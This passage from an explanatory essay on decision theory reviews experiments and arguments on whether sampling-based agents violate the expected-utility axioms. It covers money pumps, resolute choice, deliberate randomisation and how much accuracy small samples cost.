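| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to choose at least once | 50 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 46 |
| Violated transitivity | 77 | 67 | 64 | 56 | 36 |
| Violated independence | 98 | 84 | 87 | 85 | 76 |
| Violated dominance | 21 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Fitted expected utility in every choice | 74 | 85 | 99 | 111 | 123 |

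(Continuity is missing because no finite set of choices can contradict it.)

Violations of transitivity fell by half although participants learned nothing new about the lotteries, so many of the early violations were probably errors. Violations of independence fell less, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The rows don't show which axiom is harder to satisfy, because five sets of lotteries tested transitivity and only one pair of menus tested independence. Declining to choose was a stable habit, and it was most common between two lotteries with awkward probabilities such as 62.5%, where 20 people declined all five times. They may have had no preference, or not wanted to do the arithmetic for a small prize.

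Dohmen and Gerasimou also consider whether people who change their answers are indifferent between the options. Over all 75 decisions, the choices of 53 participants were consistent with expected utility, 21 of them only if changed answers counted as indifference. Nobody always chose p over q, q over r and r over p. Judged by how often they chose each option, 278 participants satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 229 the moderate version and 155 the strong one. Five repetitions give only a rough estimate of these frequencies, since someone who picks an option 60% of the time has a 32% chance of picking the other one more often in five choices.

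The results on dominance are strong evidence against the simplest sampling model. Two of the menus paired a lottery with one that was clearly worse. In one of them, both lotteries had a 30% chance of 20, but the better one had a 60% chance of 10 and the worse one only 50%. An agent that drew once from each lottery would take the worse one 46.5% of the time, and with ten draws from each it would still do so about 37% of the time. The one-draw agent would make at least one such mistake in 71% of rounds, but only 7% of participants did in the first round. In the test of independence, the one-draw agent would give inconsistent answers in half of all rounds, while 32% of participants did in the first round.

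People may notice that one lottery is better before they consider any outcomes, and sample only when the choice is hard. Dominance was easy to see in these menus, which may be why so few people violated it when so many of the students in *Ever Since Allais* did. Dohmen and Gerasimou also attribute the difference to how the two experiments presented the decisions.

### Experience and time pressure

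Sampling is a more plausible account of people's choices when nobody tells them the probabilities. In studies of decisions from experience, participants learn what each option pays by trying it. Their choices are closer to those of the plain sampling agent. They give too little weight to rare outcomes, and they reverse the common-ratio pattern, as in Barron and Erev's experiment.

This neglect could arise in two ways. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, and would then ignore it even with a perfect memory. Alternatively, they may see the rare outcome but recall only a few of their trials when they choose. Only this second explanation involves sampling in the mind. An experimenter can separate the two by recording what each participant saw. If people choose whichever option had the higher average in their own trials,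 the neglect comes from the outcomes they happened to see. If they also neglect rare outcomes they saw, it comes from memory or from how they weigh what they remember.

With stated probabilities, the plain agent shows the reverse of the fourfold pattern of human choices. Suppose it uses one draw to choose between a chance of a prize and the gamble's average value for certain. It gambles 10% of the time when the chance is 10%, and 90% of the time when the chance is 90%. Sample-based expected utility reproduces the human pattern with two draws, but with one draw it predicts caution with gains and risk-taking with losses, whatever the probability.

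Da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto (2019), in *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure*, tested this prediction by limiting how long people could think. They recruited 100 people online and excluded 28, mostly for poor answers to questions where one option was obviously better. The other 72 made 60 choices with five seconds to think and 60 with a second and a half. Nearly all the choices were between a gamble and a certain amount equal to the gamble's average value.

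With five seconds, participants showed the fourfold pattern, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.04). Under severe time pressure, they paid less attention to the probability and mainly took risks with losses and avoided risks with gains. People who did better on a separate test of mental speed showed more of the fourfold pattern. Random guessing doesn't explain the change, since participants still answered 91% of the obvious questions correctly under severe pressure. However, those who did badly had already been excluded.

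The pattern of choices in the experiment changes with time, as the model predicts, but this doesn't show that people draw outcomes. The screen marked losses in red and gains in blue, so a hurried participant who noticed the colour and ignored the probability would behave in the same way. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which time pressure also strengthened the difference between gains and losses. The researchers who ran it attributed the effect to a fast, intuitive system taking over from a slower one.

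### Randomising on purpose

People's choices may vary because of error, indifference or changing tastes, but people may also vary them deliberately. In the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors (2019), an agent has a fixed preference over lotteries and sometimes prefers a mixture of two options to either one. It then randomises between them to get the mixture.

Suppose an agent is unsure which of two utility functions to use, and judges every lottery by the lower of its two expected utilities. Lottery P has expected utilities of 10 and 6, and lottery Q has 6 and 10, so the agent values each at 6. A fair coin toss between P and Q has an expected utility of 8 under both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to either lottery. This preference violates betweenness, and therefore independence.

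Such an agent can also violate monotonicity, which agents with random tastes and plain sampling agents always satisfy. If the menu contains P and a sure payment that scores 7 under both functions, the agent always takes the payment. If Q is added, the even mixture of P and Q becomes the best option, so the probability that the agent chooses P rises from zero to one half.

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested whether people randomise knowingly by asking 84 Ohio State University students to make the same choice twenty times on a single screen. Each student's pay depended on one choice from the whole session. Some questions offered a choice between a good chance of $25 and a sure $15. In others, one bet was plainly better, such as a 75% chance of $25 against a 25% chance of $25, with $5 otherwise in both cases. The other two settings were games against other players.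 In each of these four settings, nearly 70% of students varied their answers at least once. Just over half (52%) did so in all four, and 17% never did.

Because the twenty choices appeared together, forgetting or a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. Further versions of the experiment tested others:

- Some students might have expected luck to even out over twenty draws. But when a single draw determined the result of all twenty choices, just as many people varied their answers.
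- Some might have thought of the choices as a package. When students made them one at a time and learned after each whether it counted, the share who mixed in a plainly better bet's inferior alternative fell by more than 20 points, to about 40%. It stayed there when they returned to the original format. Mixing between the gamble and the sure $15 didn't fall.
- Some might have tried to please the researchers. In an online version, instructions that strongly discouraged mixing had no effect.

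Asked afterwards, most students said that they had varied their answers on purpose and gave coherent reasons.

A one-draw sampling agent would vary its answers too. If the better bet pays $25 with probability p and the worse one pays it with probability 1 − p, the agent picks the better bet with probability p, which psychologists call probability matching. But the students who never varied are harder to explain by sampling. When the chances are 55% and 45%, an agent would need about 165 draws from each bet to have an even chance of giving the same answer all twenty times. Those students more likely saw which bet was better and chose it every time.

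A preference for mixtures doesn't fully explain the results either. Someone who splits their choices evenly between a 75% and a 25% chance of $25 has a 50% chance overall, when they could have had 75%. An agent that cares only about the final odds, and prefers better ones, wouldn't do that. Agranov and colleagues conclude that any theory that fits their data must let people value randomising in itself, but this describes the behaviour without giving a reason for it.

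In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney used a two-part experiment to distinguish a taste for mixtures from noisy choice and from uncertainty about one's own preferences. Fewer than 15% of observations fitted a taste for mixtures, while about 75% fitted noisy choice. The deliberate randomisation reported in *Stable Randomization* may therefore depend partly on people seeing the same question many times at once. If most variation outside that setting is noise around a definite preference, the option a person usually chooses is a reasonable guide to what they prefer, except where small samples bias the errors in one direction.

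## Whether a sampling agent can be exploited

Experiments can show how often people violate the axioms, but not whether violating them is a mistake. The best-known argument that it is a mistake is that violators can be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to show that, for each axiom, an agent who violates it would in some possible situation pay for something it could have kept for free, or come very close to doing so.

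### Pumping a cycle

In Gustafsson's story, an academic with circular preferences over three contracts starts with the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to exchange it for the assistant job, $20 to exchange that for the associate job, and $20 to exchange that for the full professorship. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Even a trader who isn't greedy can exploit someone with circular preferences. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who lets customers choose how small a fee to pay for each swap. A customer with circular preferences still ends up poorer and no better off otherwise. A common reply, which Dougherty calls the foresight response, is that a customer who foresaw the whole series of trades would refuse them.

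Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version, and gives another in which the dean asks for the money first. The academic has the full professorship and knows that the dean will make up to three offers:

1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the negotiation.
2. If the academic refuses, exchange it for the associate job.
3. If the academic refuses again, exchange it for the assistant job.

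The academic reasons backwards from the third offer. They would accept it, because they prefer the assistant job to the full professorship. If they refused the second offer, they would therefore end up with the assistant job. They prefer the associate job, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then leave them with the associate job. They would rather have the full professorship, even for $20, so they accept the first offer and pay $20 for a contract they already have.

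The argument assumes that the academic has fixed preferences, is otherwise rational, and knows the whole decision problem in advance. The last condition matters because losing money to someone with better information isn't a sign of irrationality. The argument also assumes that it is always worth paying some small amount to get an option one strictly prefers, and that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible when the agent makes it.

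### Pumping a violation of independence

Gustafsson's pump against violations of independence has the same structure as Kosonen's pump against cut-off rules. Suppose someone prefers a sure 3 to an 80% chance of 4, but prefers a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. They hold a ticket with a 25% chance of winning the 80% gamble, so their overall chance of getting 4 is 20%. If the ticket wins, a dealer will let them exchange the gamble for a sure 3. They can also pay the dealer a small fee now to cancel that offer.

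They pay because they know they would otherwise accept the later offer and end up with a 25% chance of 3. If they had refused both offers, they would have had the same ticket without the fee, and been better off whatever the outcome of the draw.

The post *Money pumping* argues that an agent who satisfies independence is safe from a related kind of exploitation. Suppose the agent trades one lottery for another it prefers, and the same draw will turn each of them into one of two further lotteries. Independence implies that, for at least one result of the draw, the agent ends up with something better than it would have had without the trade. The dealer therefore can't be certain of getting the agent back to where it started through trades the agent is willing to make.

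The other two axioms are harder to defend in this way. For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and the dealer takes on an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up. In the simplest pump for completeness, the agent may pay but doesn't have to. Gustafsson considers this pump implausible because the dealer might only exchange one thing for another, so he uses a more elaborate one. Every pump against a sampling agent has the same weakness as the simple pump, because the agent might refuse any offer.

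### Selling dice to a sampler

A dealer can still make money from an agent that sometimes refuses. The three lotteries described earlier form a cycle for an agent that draws once from each option. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. Suppose utility equals money and the agent considers each offer on its own. The agent holds A, and the dealer offers to swap it for C for a fee of 0.5.

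The agent draws once from each lottery and accepts if C's draw is higher by more than the fee. Draws from different lotteries always differ by at least 1, so the fee never affects the decision, and the agent accepts with probability 5/9. It is equally likely to accept when the dealer then offers B for C, and then A for B. All three lotteries have an expected utility of 5, so swapping them doesn't change the agent's expected utility, but the fees take an average of 5/9 × 0.5 = 5/18, or about 0.28, per offer. After a hundred offers, the agent has lost about 28 on average, more than five times the expected utility of its lottery.

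The dealer can also profit without a cycle. Suppose the agent holds A and the dealer offers to swap it for an identical copy for the same fee. The copy's draw is higher in three of the nine equally likely pairs of draws, so the agent pays a third of the time and loses 1/6 per offer on average. If the dealer sets the best fee for each scheme, the copy is more profitable than the cycle. The best single fee for the cycle is just under 3, which the agent pays a third of the time, for an average loss of almost 1. The best fee for the copy is just under 5, which the agent pays in two cases out of nine, for an average loss of about 1.1.

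Agents that satisfy the axioms can lose money in the same way. The logit agent satisfies all four when preference is defined as what it usually chooses, but with a sensitivity of 1 it pays 0.5 to swap a lottery for an identical copy 38% of the time. A person with random tastes never pays for a copy, because no utility function ranks a lottery with a fee above the same lottery without one. So losing money on repeated offers is evidence of noisy evaluation, whether or not the agent's preferences are circular.

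We can isolate the effect of the cycle by using the version in which the dealer asks for the money first. Suppose the agent holds A, knows the three offers (pay 0.5 to keep A, take B, take C), and knows how often it would accept each. At the third offer it would exchange A for C with probability 5/9, so it treats refusing the second offer as a lottery between C and A. It would take B over that lottery 50.6% of the time. At the first offer, it would therefore pay the fee 47.6% of the time, whereas an agent with fixed circular preferences would always pay. If B and C were copies of A, the sampling agent would pay only a third of the time, so the cycle accounts for the difference.

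Whether this counts against the sampler's preferences depends on what those preferences are. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options a certain way when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. The sampler is like a calculator whose answers to the same sum vary. The preferences given by its average estimates satisfy every axiom, so if those are its real preferences, the dealer is profiting from its errors in applying them.

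### Remembering earlier draws

The sampler's losses depend on its making new draws for every offer, so an obvious remedy is to have it remember earlier draws. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, studied agents that compare three lotteries in pairs. If the agent makes one new draw from each lottery in every comparison, its three choices form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. For A, B and C, the rate is 26%, slightly more than the 25% it would be if the agent made each choice by coin toss. If the agent remembers only its draws from the previous comparison, the maximum falls to 25%, and the rate for A, B and C, compared in that order, falls to 12%.

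The order of comparison affects how likely an agent with this partial memory is to form a cycle. Rubinstein and Segal imagine a helper who chooses the order to prevent cycles. If each lottery has two outcomes, the helper can keep the chance of a cycle at or below 1/16. A dealer would choose the order to make a cycle more likely.

An agent that keeps one estimate for each lottery and reuses it can't choose in a circle, because it always ranks the lotteries by the same numbers. If a dealer offers it C, then B, then A and so on, it moves to the lottery with the highest estimate and stays there. With a fee of 0.5, it loses 0.46 on average and never more than 1, however many offers the dealer makes.

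To avoid being exploited, the agent has to store its estimates and not just its decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone could exploit an agent that has no preference between two options until it must choose, then tosses a coin and keeps to the result. Nobody can get this agent to trade back and forth between two options, but with three, separate coin tosses produce a cycle a quarter of the time, and the agent would then follow it forever. A sampler that remembers only which lottery won each comparison has the same problem. With lotteries A, B and C, it settles into a cycle 26% of the time, and a dealer who discovers the direction can then collect 0.5 on every offer, so the agent would be better off forgetting the results.

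Stored estimates restore transitivity but not independence. Suppose an agent has drawn once from each of four lotteries and stored these estimates:

| Lottery | Estimate | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Sure 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20% chance of 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% chance of 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

In 16% of cases, the agent prefers the gamble, an 80% chance of 4, to the sure 3, but prefers a 25% chance of 3 to a 20% chance of 4. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of 3, and a dealer offers to let it exchange the 3, if it wins, for the gamble. The agent foresees that it would accept, which would leave it with a 20% chance of 4. It estimates that chance at 0 and its original ticket at 3, so it will pay any fee below 3 to cancel the offer, even though the ticket's expected value is only 0.75.

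The agent could instead estimate a mixture from its parts. If it estimates the gamble at 4, it would value a quarter chance of playing the gamble at 1. This restores independence if the agent always breaks lotteries into the same parts. But if the parts are single outcomes, the agent is calculating expected utility exactly, which sampling was meant to avoid.

### Shared draws, larger samples and refusals

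An agent that scores both options on the same sampled state never pays to swap an option for another with the same outcome in every state, because its two estimates are always equal. Cycles can still occur if the agent samples a new state for each offer. Each of the acts X, Y and Z pays more than the next in two of three states, with X following Z. The agent therefore accepts each swap around the cycle two-thirds of the time. At a fee of 0.5, it loses 1/3 per offer on average, more than it loses on the dice.

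An agent that uses the same sampled states for every offer maximises expected utility with mistaken beliefs, so no series of trades that it accepts can leave it worse off in every state. It can still lose a lot because of those beliefs. For example, if it has sampled a single coin toss that landed heads, it will pay almost 1 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and will give away a bet that pays 1 on tails.

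An agent that recognises identical or dominated options won't pay for copies either, but a dealer can still exploit it with the dice. Even after the fee, C isn't worse than A at every level, so A doesn't dominate it, and the same is true of the other two swaps. A dealer can also sell the agent a near copy of A whose best outcome pays 9.6 instead of 9. With a fee of 0.5, this swap lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.3. The near copy isn't dominated, because its best outcome is still slightly better than A's after the fee. An agent that draws once accepts the swap 44% of the time.

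Larger samples reduce the losses slowly. With a hundred draws from each option, the agent pays 0.5 for a copy of A about 11.5% of the time, and with a thousand it almost never does. But the dealer can lower the fee to about 0.31, the most profitable level against a hundred draws, and the agent then loses an average of about 0.07 per offer. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving that loss takes four times as many draws.

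The agent could also refuse to buy back anything it has given up. That limits its losses on the dice to two fees, but the dealer can offer new lotteries or ask for the money first. Refusing every paid exchange would be safer, but the agent would miss good trades.

### Agents that learn

DRMacIver objects to using exploitation as an argument about preferences, because a Dutch book (a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss) works against decisions, not preferences. A dealer can extract unlimited money only from an agent that has to make the same decision every time. Real agents can learn to stop dealing with someone who keeps taking their money.

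Agents also learn about their options. DRMacIver would probably accept a durian the first time someone offered one and refuse the second, and doesn't consider that inconsistent. Similarly, a program learning which of several slot machines pays best will often change which machine it ranks highest, and its choices will contain many cycles before they stabilise.

This reply doesn't help the basic sampling agent, which forgets its draws after every choice. If it pooled them, its estimates of A, B and C would all approach 5, and the differences between them would eventually fall below the dealer's fee. DRMacIver adds that random choice should be held to limits on the sums of choice probabilities around cycles, instead of to transitivity. The sampling agent always stays within the limit that random tastes impose, but it still loses money on every offer.

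Gustafsson's argument also requires only one payment, not unlimited losses. The agent knows every offer in advance, so it learns nothing from the trades. If an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, he takes that as evidence that the original preferences were irrational. By the same reasoning, if a sampler starts remembering its draws to avoid losses, that is evidence that forgetting them was a fault.

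Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that circular choices can be justified for someone who wants whichever option is likelier to turn out better, because that ranking can itself be circular, as it is with the dice. The sampler lacks this justification. It aims for the highest average utility and favours the likelier winner only because its samples are small.

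### The dispute over independence

An agent might need to avoid cycles but not need to satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on LessWrong, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before finding that geometry could do without it.

The post treats a 1988 result by Peter Hammond as the strongest argument for the independence axiom. Hammond showed that independence follows from dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out its plans, and consequentialism, which here means that each choice depends only on what is still possible. The post argues that dynamic consistency alone prevents exploitation, so an agent can give up both consequentialism and independence without becoming exploitable. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen called this policy of making a plan and sticking to it "resolute choice".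 Kosonen considered it as a defence of cut-off rules. The ticket holder who pays to cancel a later offer could avoid the fee by resolving to refuse the offer.

The post originally also claimed that an agent cannot be exploited if it predicts its future choices and plans around them. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free, as the academic does when the dean asks for the money first. The post now includes a correction, which leaves resolute choice as the main defence.

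Gustafsson argues that resolute choice doesn't make the original preferences rational. A ticket holder who still prefers the sure 3 when the dealer offers it, but keeps the gamble, acts against their own preference. If the plan has changed their preference, they avoid exploitation by giving up the preference they were defending. They might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because their reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

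Thornley put the first two of these objections to the post's author, who replied with an example from ergodicity economics. This approach, developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, judges gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Suppose a coin toss raises a stake by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The stake grows by 5% per round on average, but one win and one loss leave only 90% of it. Someone who bets everything every round will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, so an agent that wants long-run growth bets only part of its wealth. The author argues that this agent neither acts against its preferences nor changes them, because its aim concerns its whole future and is the same at every step.

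One commenter answered that an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility of wealth would make the same bets and satisfy independence. The author replied that the theory differs from log utility when gains add instead of multiply, because it then values money at face value. The author concluded that an agent's preference between two gambles can depend on what else is in the package, which independence forbids.

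Another commenter pointed out that the example needs a case in which the agent follows its plan even though a fresh evaluation would favour something else. The post doesn't give one. If the agent's aim never conflicts with its plan, it doesn't need to be resolute, so the example can't show that resolute choice is rational when the two conflict.

The post also defends the usual answers to the Allais choices by arguing that an agent with a large safety net can take more risk. The same commenter pointed out that people do the opposite, since they take the safe option when the shared 89% chance pays a million and the risky one when it pays nothing. Other commenters repeated the argument that disappointment is part of the outcome. One suggested testing this with choices where the money goes to charity and the chooser never learns the result. If people still gave the Allais answers, their own disappointment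 couldn't be the reason.

The post also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who thinks utility theory wrongly assumes that people stop caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. An agent that still cared about those worlds would choose a single policy covering every possible observation and judge it as a whole. A commenter replied that such an agent still satisfies the independence axiom when it chooses between policies.

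Hammond's theorem allows for a resolute agent that violates independence without being exploitable, but being resolute does little to protect a sampler. Suppose the sampler holds A and faces the same three offers, the first of which is to pay 0.5 to keep A. It now draws once for each of four plans (pay and keep A, take B, take C, or refuse everything) and commits to the plan with the highest draw. It still chooses to pay 23% of the time. Being resolute stops an agent from abandoning a good plan, but the sampler misjudges which plan is good. If it uses the same draw of A to score both paying to keep A and refusing everything, it never pays.

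## Whether sampling gives good results

A dealer who knows how an agent samples can take its money, but most choices don't involve such a dealer. An agent could therefore break the axioms and still do well in the choices it faces. To judge it by results, we have to compare its average payoff with that of other methods, after subtracting the value of the resources each method uses.

### Can randomness itself help?

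Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, asks whether an agent should ever let a coin decide. The usual answer is that a coin can't beat the best fixed action. If an agent takes action a₁ with probability r₁, a₂ with probability r₂ and so on, its expected utility is

r₁EU(a₁) + r₂EU(a₂) + … + rₙEU(aₙ).

The expected utility of choosing at random is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the possible actions, so at least one of those actions is as good as randomising. Randomising therefore lowers expected utility unless the actions it might select all tie for best. This argument assumes that randomising affects the result only through the action it selects. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the opponent learns the player's strategy before moving.

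Icard accepts two exceptions. In one, the agent has to act before it can work out which action is best, and the best option it has found so far involves randomising. For example, a footballer who fears that the goalkeeper will see through any plan can secure an even chance of picking the right side by choosing at random, though more thought might reveal something better. Icard quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that every randomised method has a nonrandomised alternative that gives better results but "requires more thinking".

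The other exception to Jaynes's claim is an agent with limited memory. Suppose a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. Running a sign carries a 10% chance of a ticket costing 20, for an expected cost of 2. Each stop wears the car more than the last, so K stops cost 1.1ᴷ in total. A driver who can count should stop 32 times and run three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. Without randomizing, a driver who remembers nothing must either always stop, at a cost of 28.1, or never stop, at an expected cost of 70. Running each sign with probability 10% costs 27.4 on average, less than either.

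Limited memory also makes learning harder. In another of Icard's examples, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and an agent with only two memory states has to guess which. The best non-random rule is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses but barely better than chance after 500, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. If each later head instead gives the agent a 3% chance of returning to its first guess, it is right about 77% of the time, however long the tosses continue.

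Pigeons may use randomness in the same way. Icard describes a 1993 experiment in which Machado rewarded pigeons for producing every short sequence of left and right pecks equally often. When the reward depended only on pairs of pecks, the birds learned to repeat left-left-right-right. When it depended on triples, a repeating pattern would have needed eight pecks. None of the birds repeated such a pattern, and almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance.

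These benefits depend on a fixed limit on memory. Icard notes that most computer scientists expected randomness to add no power to computation when memory can grow slowly with the size of the problem.

The sampling agent's choices vary because it saves computation by estimating from random draws, not because it prefers randomness. Between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, it would do better to always take the gamble. It could save as much computation by using a fixed list of numbers to select its draws. A random sampler is equivalent to an agent that picks such a list at random and then follows it, so the averaging argument applies to lists too. For any given mix of problems, some fixed list does at least as well as a randomly chosen one. Sampling can still be justified by the computation it saves.

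### What the errors cost

In the choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the savings don't have to be large:

| Method | Takes the gamble | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 3.10 |
| 1 draw | 80% | 3.16 |
| 3 draws | 51% | 3.10 |
| 5 draws | 74% | 3.15 |
| 100 draws | 89% | 3.18 |
| Exact calculation | 100% | 3.20 |

The average loss from a single draw is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the gap in expected utility. The gap here is only 0.2, so the average loss is 0.04.

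There is also a general limit on the average loss. Suppose every outcome's utility lies within a range of width R, and the better option's expected utility is higher by Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely sample averages are to be far from their expected values, implies that an agent with n draws chooses the worse option with probability at most e^(−nΔ²/R²). Multiplying this probability by Δ bounds the average loss, which is at most about 0.43R/√n whatever the value of Δ. With a hundred draws, the average loss is at most about 4% of the range.

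This guarantee is weak when the range of payoffs is wide. An exact maximiser choosing between a sure 1 and a 1% chance of 1,000 takes the gamble, which has an expected value of 10. The one-draw agent takes it only 1% of the time and averages 1.09.

Even with modest prizes, sampling often does worse than it does with the 80% gamble. Suppose the prize is still 4, but its probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An agent that knew the probability each time would average 3.125. The one-draw agent averages 2.83, less than the 3 it would get by always taking the sure option, because a single win leads it to accept many gambles worth less than 3.

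### One sample per decision

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known argument that taking few samples can be the best policy. In many experiments, people's answers vary as if each came from one or a few samples of what they believe. Vul and colleagues asked how many samples such a person should take if sampling uses time that could go to further decisions.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which is right. The probability p that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent samples an odd number k of possible states of the world and takes the action that is right in more of them. The table shows its accuracy, and its score over 100 seconds if acting takes one second and each sample takes a tenth of a second.

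| Samples per decision | Right answers | Right answers in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 61 |
| 3 | 70% | 54 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 48 |
| No limit | 75% | Near 0 |

Even an agent that knows p is right only 75% of the time on average, and the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. When wrong answers carry no penalty, one sample beats guessing if acting takes more than three times as long as sampling, and three samples beat one only if it takes more than 39 times as long. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They get similar results for choices among up to 32 options, for answers on a continuous scale, and for agents that can stop sampling early.

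The conclusion depends heavily on how long it takes to draw a sample compared with acting on a decision. Vul and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that acting takes about ten times as long, because most experimental trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this "speculation". They also assume that other decisions are waiting. Someone choosing a house has no queue of similar choices, so they lose much less, relative to the stakes, by thinking for an extra hour. The model also treats each sample as an exact, independent draw from the agent's beliefs, and producing such a draw could take a lot of calculation.

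More importantly for the axioms, *One and Done?* also assumes that every right answer is worth the same, every wrong answer loses the same amount, and the agent scores both actions on the same sampled states. Under these conditions, the agent chooses the action with the higher expected utility more than half the time, whatever the sample size, so its usual choices satisfy all four axioms. The failures of transitivity and independence come from payoffs of different sizes, which this version of the model leaves out. The paper therefore doesn't show that those failures are worth accepting.

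Vul and colleagues tested one prediction of their account, that people take more samples when more is at stake. They compared 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the more likely outcome, and measured the stakes by how much more a perfect strategy would earn than a one-sample strategy. The correlation between the two was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. This supports the prediction, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

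### Later evidence on small samples

A person who bases each prediction on one sample will match probabilities. If one button pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, they press the better one 70% of the time and win 58% of the time, when they could have won 70% by always pressing it. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy in human and non-human primates* disputes that this is what people and other primates normally do. Some "over-match", which means choosing the better button more than 70% of the time but not always. A person who followed the majority of three samples would do this, choosing the better button 78% of the time and winning 61% of the time.

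*Matching provides efficient decisions* is more favourable to matching. In its simulations of 9,000 settings with two to ten options, matching earned 90.2% of the possible gain after one evaluation of each option. Agents that tried to maximise needed at least 16 evaluations on average to do as well. But matching in these simulations means dividing effort between options in proportion to their worth, as an animal might divide its time between patches of food. An agent that has to pick one lottery can't divide its effort this way.

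When people can sample the outside world, they often take more than one draw. *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty* analysed 40,081 choices between two unknown lotteries. Participants could try the lotteries for free before choosing, and they drew about 27 outcomes per choice on average. According to the review *Active information sampling in health and disease*, people gather more information than is worthwhile in some tasks and less in others. Vul and colleagues distinguish such draws from samples taken in the mind, but expect similar trade-offs for both.

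Imperfect sampling doesn't necessarily make results much worse. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, participants had a fixed budget for testing fruit from imaginary apricot suppliers. With small budgets they tested as many suppliers as possible, and with large ones they concentrated on a few. They spread their tests too evenly among the suppliers they chose, but this had little effect on the quality of the fruit they got. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* found the same tendency to spread tests evenly.

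People may also seem to rely on a single sample because the task doesn't reward using more. When asked for the main colour in an array of circles, they often seem to retain little more than one sample of what they saw. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues that they may have had no reason to retain more, and describes three experiments in which success increasingly required knowing the whole distribution of colours.

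### Sampling data, beliefs or actions

Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions*, point out that "sampling" refers to several different shortcuts. They write the best action as the one that maximises

Σₛ U(A, s) · P(s | x),

where A is an action, s a possible state of the world and x the available data. Their example is dressing for a party. A guest can ask a few friends what they know about it (sampling data), imagine a few kinds of party it might turn out to be (sampling beliefs), and consider a few outfits from the wardrobe (sampling actions).

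Only some of these shortcuts lead to violations of transitivity and independence. A guest who asks only three friends but reasons correctly from their answers still maximises expected utility given what they know. A guest who draws five outfits at random from a large wardrobe and evaluates them exactly may miss the best outfit, but they rank the five correctly and, on average, choose one better than five-sixths of the wardrobe. The violations come from sampling beliefs and from treating a few observations as the true probabilities.

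Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, apply action sampling to artificial agents, which often face far too many possible plans to check them all. Their agent draws a plan at random and accepts it with probability

e^(α(U − U*)),

where U is the plan's utility, U* is the highest utility available and α is how demanding the agent is. If it rejects the plan, it draws another. In one of their examples, there are a million plans whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. When α is 10, the agent inspects about 19 plans on average and gets a utility of 0.89. When α is 100, it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. Finding the very best plan would mean inspecting all million.

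If the agent has two options and is equally likely to draw either, this procedure gives the logit rule. The choices it makes most often then satisfy all four axioms, so limited resources don't by themselves force an agent to violate independence, but a habit can. Suppose the agent draws a familiar option 90% of the time, and the unfamiliar one is better by 0.3. With α at 10, it picks the unfamiliar option 69% of the time. Mixing both options half and half with the same third outcome shrinks the gap to 0.15, and the agent then picks the mixture containing the unfamiliar option only 33% of the time.

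Researchers still use models of this kind. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a rule, based on earlier work by Ortega and Braun, that makes choices less random as evidence accumulates.

### An agent that pays for each sample

An agent with a fixed sample size draws just as often in easy choices as in hard ones. DRMacIver describes an agent that instead decides after each draw whether to take another. It starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each lottery it might be facing, and updates these probabilities after each draw. Every draw also takes away some utility, so the agent stops when the expected gain from more information is smaller than that loss.

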